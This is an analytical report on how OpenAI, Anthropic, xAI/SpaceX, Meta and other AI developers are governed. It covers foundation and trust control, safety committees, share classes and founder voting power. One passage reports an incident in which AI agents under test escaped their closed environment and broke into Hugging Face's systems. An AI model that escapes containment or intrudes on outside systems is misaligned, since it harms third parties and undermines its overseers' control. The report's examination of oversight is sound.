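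A public listing would not necessarily end the foundation's control. The company needs the foundation's written approval to create stock that carries a vote on directors, except for certain issues of Class B shares. But the foundation's board can give that approval or give up the Class N stock. A listing would also give the company a market price, so directors who delayed a model could see how investors reacted within minutes.

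### What OpenAI promised the two states

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on largely the same conditions. Those conditions require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is a considerable exception to the normal rule that a public benefit corporation's directors must balance the two.

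The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the foundation's board. It oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and it can require safeguards, including halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The California agreement also requires the company to give the committee, by contract, "an effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security.

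Other conditions require the company to give the foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its Class N rights.

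Much depends on what counts as a safety and security question, which the California agreement does not define. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said its concerns covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and went well beyond existential risk. The article gives the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health.

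The company's directors could read the phrase more narrowly. A military contract or an earlier launch date may affect safety, but if no one calls it a safety question, the directors could weigh profits as usual. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

### Who decides on a release?

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release under its Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated for the task ordinarily then decides whether those safeguards are enough, but the foundation's committee can intervene.

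A busy or divided committee holds up a release that needs its approval, but lets through one that goes ahead unless the committee objects. The phrase "effective approval right" suggests that releases need approval, and Kolter has testified about a "final review" of models. But OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the right, and as of September 2026 it had not updated the April 2025 framework to mention the committee's power to halt a release.

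The committee had four members in late 2025, all part-time directors. Altman had left in 2024. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that the three members other than Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command.

### The same people on both boards

Most of the foundation's directors supervise themselves. In September 2026, all ten except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In a vote to replace the company's directors for neglecting the mission, nearly all of the foundation's directors would be deciding whether to keep their own seats.

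By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead Nubank and BNY, which are customers too. Customers usually want better models soon, though they don't necessarily want OpenAI to take risks, since an unsafe model could hurt their own businesses.

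OpenAI says the Foundation and the company share directors to avoid "fragmented governance", and Altman's dismissal in 2023 lends this some support. The directors who dismissed him knew too little about the staff and were too distant to win them over. People who attend the company's board meetings should learn of problems earlier and have more credibility when they act.

But a director can get the information without a vote on the company's board. Kolter attends the company's board and committee meetings as an observer, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they are told about safety. He owes a duty only to the foundation. If this arrangement works for Kolter, it could work for most of the foundation's other directors.

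In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced a second director on similar terms, Paul Christiano. He would also join the safety committee and attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He kept his post as a government adviser but will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

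Christiano's appointment met Delaware's condition that, within a year, at least two foundation directors must not sit on the company's board. It is less clear whether it met California's condition, which requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board ("NFP" is the nonprofit). If "current" means someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed, Christiano does not qualify. His appointment also left nine people on both boards, while taking an existing director off the company's board would have left eight. Still, someone who has never sat on the company's board may well be more independent than someone who has just left it.

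If nobody else has left, Kolter and Christiano now hold two of the foundation's eleven votes. They would need the votes of four of the nine shared directors to remove anyone from the company's board. On the safety committee they would be two of five members, so they would need only one more vote for a majority.

Shared directors can also face conflicts over money alone. OpenAI has reportedly proposed that AI companies give the US government 5 percent of their stock. At a valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth $42.6 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares, all shareholders would share the cost, and the foundation would lose about $9.5 billion. If the shares came from the foundation's own holding, it would lose the full $42.6 billion. Not For Private Gain noted in September that OpenAI had not said which it intended. Nearly all the directors who would negotiate for the foundation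 also owe duties to the company.

### What would a delay cost the foundation?

If the committee delays a model and the company's value falls by 5 percent from $852 billion, the loss is $42.6 billion, and a holder of 26 percent bears about $11 billion of it. The table shows the same calculation for the smaller stake the foundation probably has now, for the latest valuation, and for a foundation that had sold half its shares.

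| Company's value | Foundation's stake | Foundation's loss |
|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | 26% | about $11 billion |
| $852 billion | 22.3% | about $9.5 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | about 22% | about $14 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | about 11%, after selling half | about $7 billion |

The foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against the risks of AI, and $11 billion is 44 percent of that. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At that rate, the $11 billion it would lose through the delay would fund eleven years of grants.

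Yet the foundation would not have to cancel any of them. A 26 percent stake would still be worth about $210 billion after the fall, enough to fund the whole commitment eight times over. The directors also do not personally own the stake, though one who cares about curing diseases may still find it hard to give up $11 billion of future medical research because of a risk that might never come about.

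Taylor argues that the stake serves the mission because the foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds. The stake also gives the foundation a reason to watch the company, since an accident that ruined OpenAI would ruin the foundation too. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on who the accident would harm.

Suppose that releasing a model at once carries a probability q of an accident that would halve the company's value. A delay would prevent the accident but would certainly cost the company 5 percent. An owner who cares only about the value of the shares prefers the delay when

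0.5q > 0.05,

which means when q is above 10 percent. Now suppose that the accident would also do $1 trillion of harm to people outside the company. If we count everyone's losses, in billions of dollars, the delay is better when

q(426 + 1,000) > 42.6,

which means when q is above about 3 percent. If the risk is between 3 and 10 percent, the foundation should delay the model for the sake of its mission and release it for the sake of its shares.

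A larger stake does not change the 10 percent threshold, because a holder of 26 percent gains and loses in the same proportion as a holder of 1 percent. It gives the foundation more reason to watch for dangers, but only the dangers that would worry any shareholder.

The foundation could reduce this conflict by selling ordinary shares, without losing any control. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, plans to press the foundation to diversify, mainly because the value of its one large asset could collapse. The law does not require it to sell. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that US private foundations generally have to pay out 5 percent of their assets a year. On a stake of $190 billion,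 that would be about $9.5 billion.

A foundation about to sell $20 billion of stock would want a high price that month, so it would be especially reluctant to announce a delay. It could avoid most of this problem by committing years ahead to sell the same number of shares each quarter, whatever the price.

### Has the committee ever stopped a model?

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever used its power. In May 2026 he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that its requests for more information had held up other models many times, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites. He said the company had not resisted.

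In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony and, in a way, the failed dismissal of Altman are some evidence that it has. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and there is no public record of the committee refusing a release outright. The company's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

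The most serious known incident since the restructuring happened during testing rather than a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed testing three days later.

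A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because the agents did the damage during testing. The committee also oversees development, so it could perhaps have ordered the tests to stop, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

OpenAI then paused AI training for two weeks to improve security, at what it called "great cost", Fortune (2026) reported in August. The new controls would increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20 percent. OpenAI announced the pause as its own decision, and there is no public sign that the committee ordered it.

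Investors did not seem to mind the pause much. The $1.2 trillion valuation they offered in September was about 41 percent above the March valuation. This is weak evidence about the cost of a pause, because much else changed in those months and OpenAI later had to lower its fundraising targets. Even so, a loss of 5 percent may be too high an estimate for a short delay. If so, directors who relied on that estimate would be more timid than they needed to be.

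The foundation has apparently done little to equip itself for oversight. Not For Private Gain found public evidence that it had hired people to run its grant programmes, but none of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. As of September, it had not appointed a chief executive. Taylor testified at the trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

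Company employees may be helping the committee out of public view. If they are not, the foundation's board could demand that they do, since it has the final say over what resources it reasonably needs. If ownership alone made a controller watchful, a stake of nearly $200 billion should have made the foundation want its own experts, but so far the stake seems to have led it to build an organisation for spending the money.

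The committee therefore depends heavily on the company's own safety staff, and the company has been reorganising them. OpenAI's head of safety systems left in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company later broke up its preparedness team, as it had two earlier safety teams. The preparedness staff may continue their work elsewhere in the company, and Christiano has the experience to question their results. But he and Kolter can ask for a delay only if somebody at OpenAI notices the danger and tells them.

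## Can trustees with no shares steer Anthropic?

The OpenAI Foundation has a fortune to protect and has so far built little capacity for oversight. Anthropic's trustees own none of the company's stock, so they gain nothing when its price rises, yet they choose most of its directors. Whether they can steer Anthropic depends on how secure their power to choose directors is and how they use it.

### The 2023 design

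In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. It had created a new kind of share for the trust alone, Class T, that lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, call the shares' original financial claim "very small", and Anthropic has since removed it. All three worked on the trust's design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know it well but have a reason to present it favourably.

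The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on reappointment. The remaining trustees fill vacancies by majority vote, and nobody outside the trust votes on who serves. The lawyers compare this to how directors of a nonprofit hospital choose their successors, and they say the short terms make trustees face their colleagues' judgement often.

Trustees also need to know what the company is doing. Under an agreement with Anthropic, they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense.

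Anthropic must also warn the trust before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The warning gives trustees no veto, so those who object have to persuade the directors or replace the ones they elected. It therefore helps only if it comes early enough for them to do so.

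Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. It did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. This makes the trust hard to judge from outside, because several quiet years could mean it is working as intended or doing nothing.

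### Was the transfer of seats slow?

Under the 2023 plan, the trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, and then a majority of three within four years, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic said that the gradual transfer would let it correct mistakes, and that young companies often work best without too many people to satisfy. The board later grew to seven members, which raised the majority to four.

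| Date | Directors the trust could elect | What happened to the seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One of five | The trust did not fill the seat that year |
| May 2024 | At least one | Jay Kreps joined |
| May 2025 | At least two | Reed Hastings joined |
| February 2026 | Four of seven | Chris Liddell joined |
| 14 April 2026 | Four of seven | Vas Narasimhan joined, filling the fourth seat |
| 22 May 2026 | Four of seven | Kreps resigned |
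| 7 October 2026 | Four of seven | Kreps's seat was still empty |

(Anthropic did not announce who had chosen Liddell. The post by loops infers that the trust did, because other stockholders had elected the remaining directors.)

Anthropic kept its promise about timing. It had until 2027 to give the trust a majority, and Zinner reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. In the handover model, founders and investors are most tempted to back out once a company has become very valuable, as Anthropic had by then. Anthropic's founders and investors had written the transfer into the charter, so backing out would have required changing it, whereas Google had made DeepMind no such promise.

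The trustees were slower, and did not fill their first seat until 2024. All four of their directors served together for less than six weeks in the spring of 2026, and more than four months after Kreps left, the trustees had not replaced him. They were therefore not using their power to appoint a majority of the board while Anthropic was rewriting its charter for the stock market, though finding a director for a company of this size may well take months, especially if candidates have conflicts of interest.

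### The shares after the listing

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The company now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
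| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

The partners with Class N stock include suppliers, who may have other ways to influence Anthropic, but they cannot vote against the trust or the founders. If a partner sells its stock to an unconnected buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes.

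Class F is the main change. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders had never had extra votes before and that the aim was to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now decides all three seats. The founders hold a majority of that vote, so they gained control of the investors' seat, while the trust kept its four seats.

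The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes, so any four of the seven can control them, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders do not reach a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a stockholder proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favour, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40 and the proposal passes.

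The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. Until then, it keeps its full 50.1 percent of the vote. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could decide every general vote. Anthropic describes the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but even if that is true of the group, it may not be true of the two who decide.

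Once the share lapses, Class A holders will elect the directors the trust does not choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, serving three-year terms. An investor who bought a large block of stock would therefore have to wait through several elections to replace those directors. The trust's share does not expire, so the trust should gain power as the founders leave.

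### When founders and trustees disagree

If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was dangerous, the trustees could not order the company to wait. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic explicitly told investors that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. On Popular AI's account, it could do so only through the directors it elects.

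With every seat filled, the trust's directors can outvote the other three by four to three, so a single defection would reverse the result. If each of the four had an independent 10 percent chance of siding with the founders, all four would vote against the founders about 66 percent of the time. With a 20 percent chance, that would fall to 41 percent.

The trustees could remove a director who sided with the founders. But directors owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgement. The trust would also struggle to recruit good directors if it dismissed everyone who disagreed with it. And the directors would have got most of their information about the model from the managers who wanted to release it.

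The trust can lose its board majority if a seat is empty. If the directors then split three to three, the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break the tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the new charter keeps that rule, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could decide whether the board delays a company model.

He would presumably have a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal, so the tie-break would not apply. If he could still vote as an ordinary director, the result would be three to three and he would keep his job. If the conflict kept him out of the vote, the trust's directors would win three to two.

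The trust can normally solve this problem by filling the empty seat. However, Zinner reports that filling one of its four seats requires an additional approval. If that seat were empty and approval were refused, the trust could lack a majority until the dispute ended.

| Question | Who prevails |
|---|---|
| Delaying a model, all seven seats filled | The trust's four directors, if they agree |
| Delaying a model, one trust seat empty | The chief executive, if the old tie-break still applies |
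| A stockholder proposal, or the election of the other three directors | The founders |
| A merger | Either side can block it, because it normally needs both the board and the stockholders |
| Overruling the trust | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

Adding seats to the board would not help the founders outvote the trust's directors. Anthropic told investors that these directors make up a majority of the board's authorised members, so on a board of nine the trust would need to elect at least five.

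A formal majority may not be enough, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. If four trust-appointed directors dismissed Dario Amodei, they would be removing a founder whose colleagues hold the Class F share and whose sister is the company's president. They would need a willing successor and staff prepared to work for that person.

### What the employees' vote adds

OpenAI's employees had no vote on Altman's dismissal but reversed it by threatening to leave. Anthropic gives its employees formal votes through Class E, which covers what Popular AI calls "specified protections." Mowshowitz concludes that employees and founders can overrule the trust if they act together.

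On that reading, the trustees prevail unless a majority of the founders cast the Class F votes against them and the employees then agree. The employees would therefore decide a serious dispute between the founders and the trust.

A formal vote has advantages over a threat to resign. The trustees could show the staff their evidence before anyone had to choose, which OpenAI's directors failed to do. If the ballot were secret, employees could support the trustees without their colleagues knowing. They could also express an opinion without having to damage the company.

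Employees may also understand a model's dangers better than the trustees do. If Anthropic's safety researchers thought a release should wait, the trustees could probably win enough support to survive a vote. They would have a harder time winning support to remove a popular chief executive over something most of the staff had not seen themselves.

But employees work for the founders and many own stock, so a costly delay would hurt them too. The voters will also change as Anthropic grows, and people who join one of the world's most valuable companies may vote differently from those who joined a small laboratory because of its mission. The company's managers hire these voters, and the trustees cannot choose them.

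### How Anthropic could change or end the trust

The original design had three routes for changing the trust's powers. In one, the trustees needed the stockholders' agreement. In another, they needed the agreement of the company's directors, but this route was open only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, because the trustees could then have chosen the people whose consent they needed. The trust gained that power in February 2026, so this route should now be closed.

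The third route is a stockholder supermajority, which doesn't need the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a "failsafe" for stockholders and say the required supermajority rises over time as the technology becomes more powerful. Without this failsafe, the trustees would resemble Ben & Jerry's independent directors, who "couldn't easily be removed", as Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026).

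Critics answer that the trust may then have little power when it matters, because a decision such as a costly delay might unite stockholders against the trustees.

It is also unclear which document now contains the power to overrule the trust. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter and the trust agreement used the same procedures. But loops examined the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found no provision for overriding the trust. The charter allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share, but only with the trust's consent and supermajority support from several classes of stock. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

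Press reports have put the required supermajority at 85 percent. If that is still the figure, its effect depends on which votes count. If Class F counts with its full 50.1 percent, the founders would need another 34.9 points from the Class A holders' 49.9, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes, and outside investors could not reach 85 percent without the founders.

If only Class A shares count, the founders have much less power, but perhaps still enough to block a change. They own about 240 million shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion together. We estimate that this is around 15 percent of Class A, based on the size of Amazon's, Google's and the Public Benefit Fund's non-voting holdings. That is about enough to block a change that requires 85 percent of the vote, though their stake will shrink as they give their shares away.

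The founders' votes may therefore protect the trust from investors who want faster growth, but not from the founders themselves if they want it overruled. Whether the listing made the trust safer depends on which group is more likely to want that. The founders created the trust and may be its best defenders for now, but their views could change if the trustees used it against them.

The trust could also lose its Class T share to somebody else. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for this. Even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But those provisions leave directors wide discretion, so a new holder could change a great deal by choosing different directors.

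### The founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. At the offering price, 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, so a founder who held that many and kept the pledge would give away about $16 billion and keep $4 billion.

The founders would lose the votes attached to the Class A shares they gave away, but not the 50.1 percent that the Class F share carries. Lichtenberg writes that they could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. Under the handover model, a founder who gives up the shares but keeps control probably isn't keeping it for the money. The pledge is evidence that this is true of the founders, and the evidence will be stronger once they have given the shares away.

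Giving away shares would also reduce what a delay costs the founders. Together they own roughly a tenth of a company worth about $1.4 trillion. If a delay lowered its value by 5 percent, or $70 billion, they would lose about $7 billion with their current shares and about $1.4 billion after giving away four-fifths of them. They might still care about the other $5.6 billion if it was going to causes they believed in, as the OpenAI Foundation's directors might.

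The pledge makes the founders less likely to sacrifice the mission for profit, but by shrinking their stake it also gives them less reason to avoid expensive mistakes or personal projects. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's inequality, founders who own a tenth of the company gain from a decision worth $100 million to them personally if it costs the company less than $1 billion. If they own a fiftieth, the limit is $5 billion. The trust's directors are the main people who could stop the founders from making such decisions, because the public cannot outvote Class F.

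Anthropic has separately put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Bilanz reports that the fund could give money to nonprofits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways.

The fund's shares have no votes, so it cannot control Anthropic as the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. It could give the public a share in Anthropic's success without making the trust richer. But whoever chooses the fund's gifts will have a reason to want a high share price, since a 5 percent fall would cost the fund about $3.5 billion. If the trustees chose the gifts, they would have some of the conflict of interest that their lack of shares was meant to prevent.

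### How independent are the trustees?

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Someone had to choose them, and a board that wanted a weak trust would probably not have picked Christiano, who had spent years working on the risks of advanced AI. Only one of the five, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still a trustee in October 2026, and he chairs the trust. But the board's original choice may still have some influence, because the first trustees began the chain of appointments that produced the present ones.

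The company has a role in later appointments too. The trustees make the final choice of new trustees, but they must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. They must also give the board's nominating and governance committee advance notice of appointments. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders whom the trust's board majority is meant to check, sits on that committee. Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve the committee for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

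Morley and colleagues defend the consultation as a way to combine independence with accountability and a close working relationship. Their argument has some merit, because trustees whom the managers distrusted would find it harder to learn what was happening. But a candidate whom the founders strongly opposed would be at a serious disadvantage, even if the trustees were free to appoint them.

The unpublished agreements make this harder to assess. The trust agreement could contain further rules about choosing trustees. The charter also refers to a voting agreement that the trust has apparently joined, and loops notes that this agreement might bind the trust to elect certain directors. Anthropic could have settled the question at any time since 2023 by publishing both documents, but in late October 2026 Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

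Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Anthropic told investors that the trust was meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke once chaired the US Federal Reserve. The fourth trustee, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), and the fifth seat was empty.

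One reply is that the trustees mainly choose directors, and experience running large institutions may help them judge people. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve, which has to make unpopular decisions under political pressure, and that experience is useful preparation for a dispute with a powerful company. Stubbs advises the US government on the science of national security and should be able to follow a technical argument.

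Neither the trustees nor the board's safety and risk committee includes anyone known mainly for research on how advanced AI systems go wrong. The committee's two members are Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows how a company tests dangerous products before selling them, and that experience may transfer well. But in a disagreement about a model's behaviour, the trustees and the committee would depend heavily on Anthropic's own researchers or would have to hire outside experts.

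### What has the trust influenced?

The clearest evidence of the trust's influence is its choice of directors. By October 2026 its appointees included the lead independent director, Hastings, and both members of the safety and risk committee. These are experienced executives who could probably challenge a chief executive. But an ordinary board might have chosen similar people, so the appointments alone don't show that the trust has made Anthropic more cautious.

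The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was no longer a trustee by October 2026, it wrote that this advice covers the benefits and risks of advanced AI. Advice can matter a great deal when the people receiving it know that the adviser can replace most of the board. Its effects are hard to see from outside, because managers may drop a plan before anyone outside the company hears of it.

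The release decision closest to the trust's purpose came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The trustees had no authority to impose that limit, so any influence came through their advice or their directors. Anthropic's leaders could have reached the same decision without them, since a model that helped criminals break into computer systems would have damaged the company too.

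A better test would be a disagreement in which the founders wanted to release a model and the trustees did not, with a lot of revenue at stake. The trust would then need all four of its seats filled, directors who stayed united, and enough staff support to survive an attempt to overrule it.

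## What happens when founders keep control?

A developer avoids disputes between trustees and its founder if no outsider can overrule the founder. Supporters of founder control think this arrangement protects a mission better than a trust does. A founder with most of the votes can hold back a model and keep their job even if the share price falls. Founders also tend to have staff willing to follow them, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. But nobody can make a founder with this much control put the mission first, or correct one who is wrong about what it requires.

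### xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began with a legal commitment to the public. It was formed on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal. It became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, and The Decoder quotes its stated purpose as a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required it to publish an annual report on that impact.

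xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarises a CNBC report from the following year. Musk was fighting OpenAI in court at the time over its own departure from a charitable purpose. The change may have made little difference to xAI's decisions, since directors of such companies have wide discretion anyway. But the commitment had lasted 14 months at most, and xAI had no trust or foundation whose consent it needed to drop it.

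SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats the purchase as a deal between companies under common control, because Musk controlled both. His control made it possible to combine a young, loss-making AI business with a rocket company and to fund it for years. SpaceX warns investors that its AI business may never make a profit, and that the company may choose long-term projects over others with "more short-term upside". Supporters of founder control want founders to have this freedom. But Musk had an interest on both sides of the sale, and outside shareholders usually want someone independent to check such deals.

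Adams and Ferreira (2026) report in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* that SpaceX raised more than $85 billion when it went public in June 2026, at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. They put Elon Musk's economic interest at about 42 percent, but he has more than 80 percent of the votes. Only holders of the ten-vote Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls most of those votes (Deccan Chronicle, *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*).

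The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, complained in a letter to SpaceX that a Class B share keeps its extra votes indefinitely unless its holder transfers it (CII, 2026). Because Class B holders elect most of the board, Musk could sell most of his stock and still choose most of the directors, as long as he kept more Class B shares than all the other insiders combined.

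The charter allows Musk to own businesses that compete with SpaceX and to take new opportunities to his other companies. If SpaceX had a mission-minded board that restrained its AI work, he could do the same work elsewhere.

### Meta, Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of the votes with roughly 13 percent of the shares. In 2022 he kept spending billions of dollars on virtual reality while Meta's stock lost almost two-thirds of its value. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) notes that investors blamed the share structure. Zuckerberg responded to the pressure by cutting 11,000 jobs that November, but he decided what to cut and kept the virtual reality work going. The stock nearly tripled the next year, mostly because advertising recovered and costs fell, so the rebound is weak evidence about whether he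 was right.

Zuckerberg would bear a smaller share of the loss from a bad decision than Musk would, because he owns a smaller share of his company. Under Bebchuk and Kastiel's inequality, a project worth $1 billion to the founder personally would tempt Zuckerberg if it cost Meta less than about $7.7 billion, and Musk if it cost SpaceX less than about $2.4 billion.

Zuckerberg's control also extends to what Meta considers good for the world. In July 2024 he argued publicly for releasing the weights of Meta's AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone could run them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. More capable models may well have justified the change, but no one outside Meta's management had a vote on either policy.

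Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024, seven months after he helped dismiss Altman. The company promised to build a single product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and to shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. It has not published who holds its voting power. In 2025 it turned down a takeover approach from Meta, which then hired one of the other founders, Daniel Gross. Investors had recently valued the company at $32 billion, although it sold nothing. Many start-ups with ordinary investors on the board would have found such an approach hard to refuse.

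That November, Sutskever said in an interview that he might release something earlier than planned, partly because people need to see powerful AI to prepare for it. This argument is reasonable, but investors would also be glad to hear it, and an outsider can't tell how much investors influenced it.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, avoided outside investors in its first years by funding the company through High-Flyer, his Chinese hedge fund. So in January 2025 DeepSeek could give away the weights of its R1 model, even to competitors, without having to explain to investors how it would earn the money back. Founder funding made this easier but wasn't essential, since Meta was giving away weights too. People disagree about whether such releases serve the public. They let researchers study a model and stop a few companies from monopolising the technology, but nobody can recall the weights if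 the model turns out to be dangerous.

All four founders gave up some short-term profit or a chance at it. Only Sutskever's refusal had much to do with safety, and it depended on his own resolve and his investors' patience.

### How shareholders have fared

Many companies outside AI have founders with extra votes, so there is far more evidence about them. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had unequal votes (Ritter 2026, *Initial Public Offerings*). Adams and Ferreira summarise a study by Aggarwal and colleagues, which found that founder-controlled companies with unequal votes rose from 3 percent of all listings in 1994–2006 to 19 percent in 2017–2019, while other kinds of controller did not become more common.

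Ritter also followed 9,253 companies that went public between 1980 and 2024 for up to three years from their first day of trading. He compared each with an established company of similar size and ratio of market value to book value.

| Type of company | Number | Average return relative to matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, unequal votes | 309 | +18.6 points |
| Technology, one class of stock | 3,025 | −2.4 points |
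| Other industries, unequal votes | 615 | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, one class of stock | 5,304 | −13.8 points |

Nearly all of the advantage is in technology, and even there a few very successful companies can raise the average a lot. A single stock that beat its match by 1,000 percentage points would add more than three points to the average for 309 companies.

Three years is also too short to show what happens as a founder ages. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched 563 companies that listed with unequal votes between 1980 and 2019 to single-class companies of similar industry, size and profitability. They compared the two groups' Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. At the end of the year of listing, it averaged 3.20 for the companies with unequal votes and 2.81 for the others. By the seventh year, it was about 0.2 lower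 for the companies with unequal votes than for the others.

Companies run by founders younger than 49 had the early advantage. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between the insiders' votes and their shares had widened, as we would expect from Bebchuk and Kastiel's inequality.

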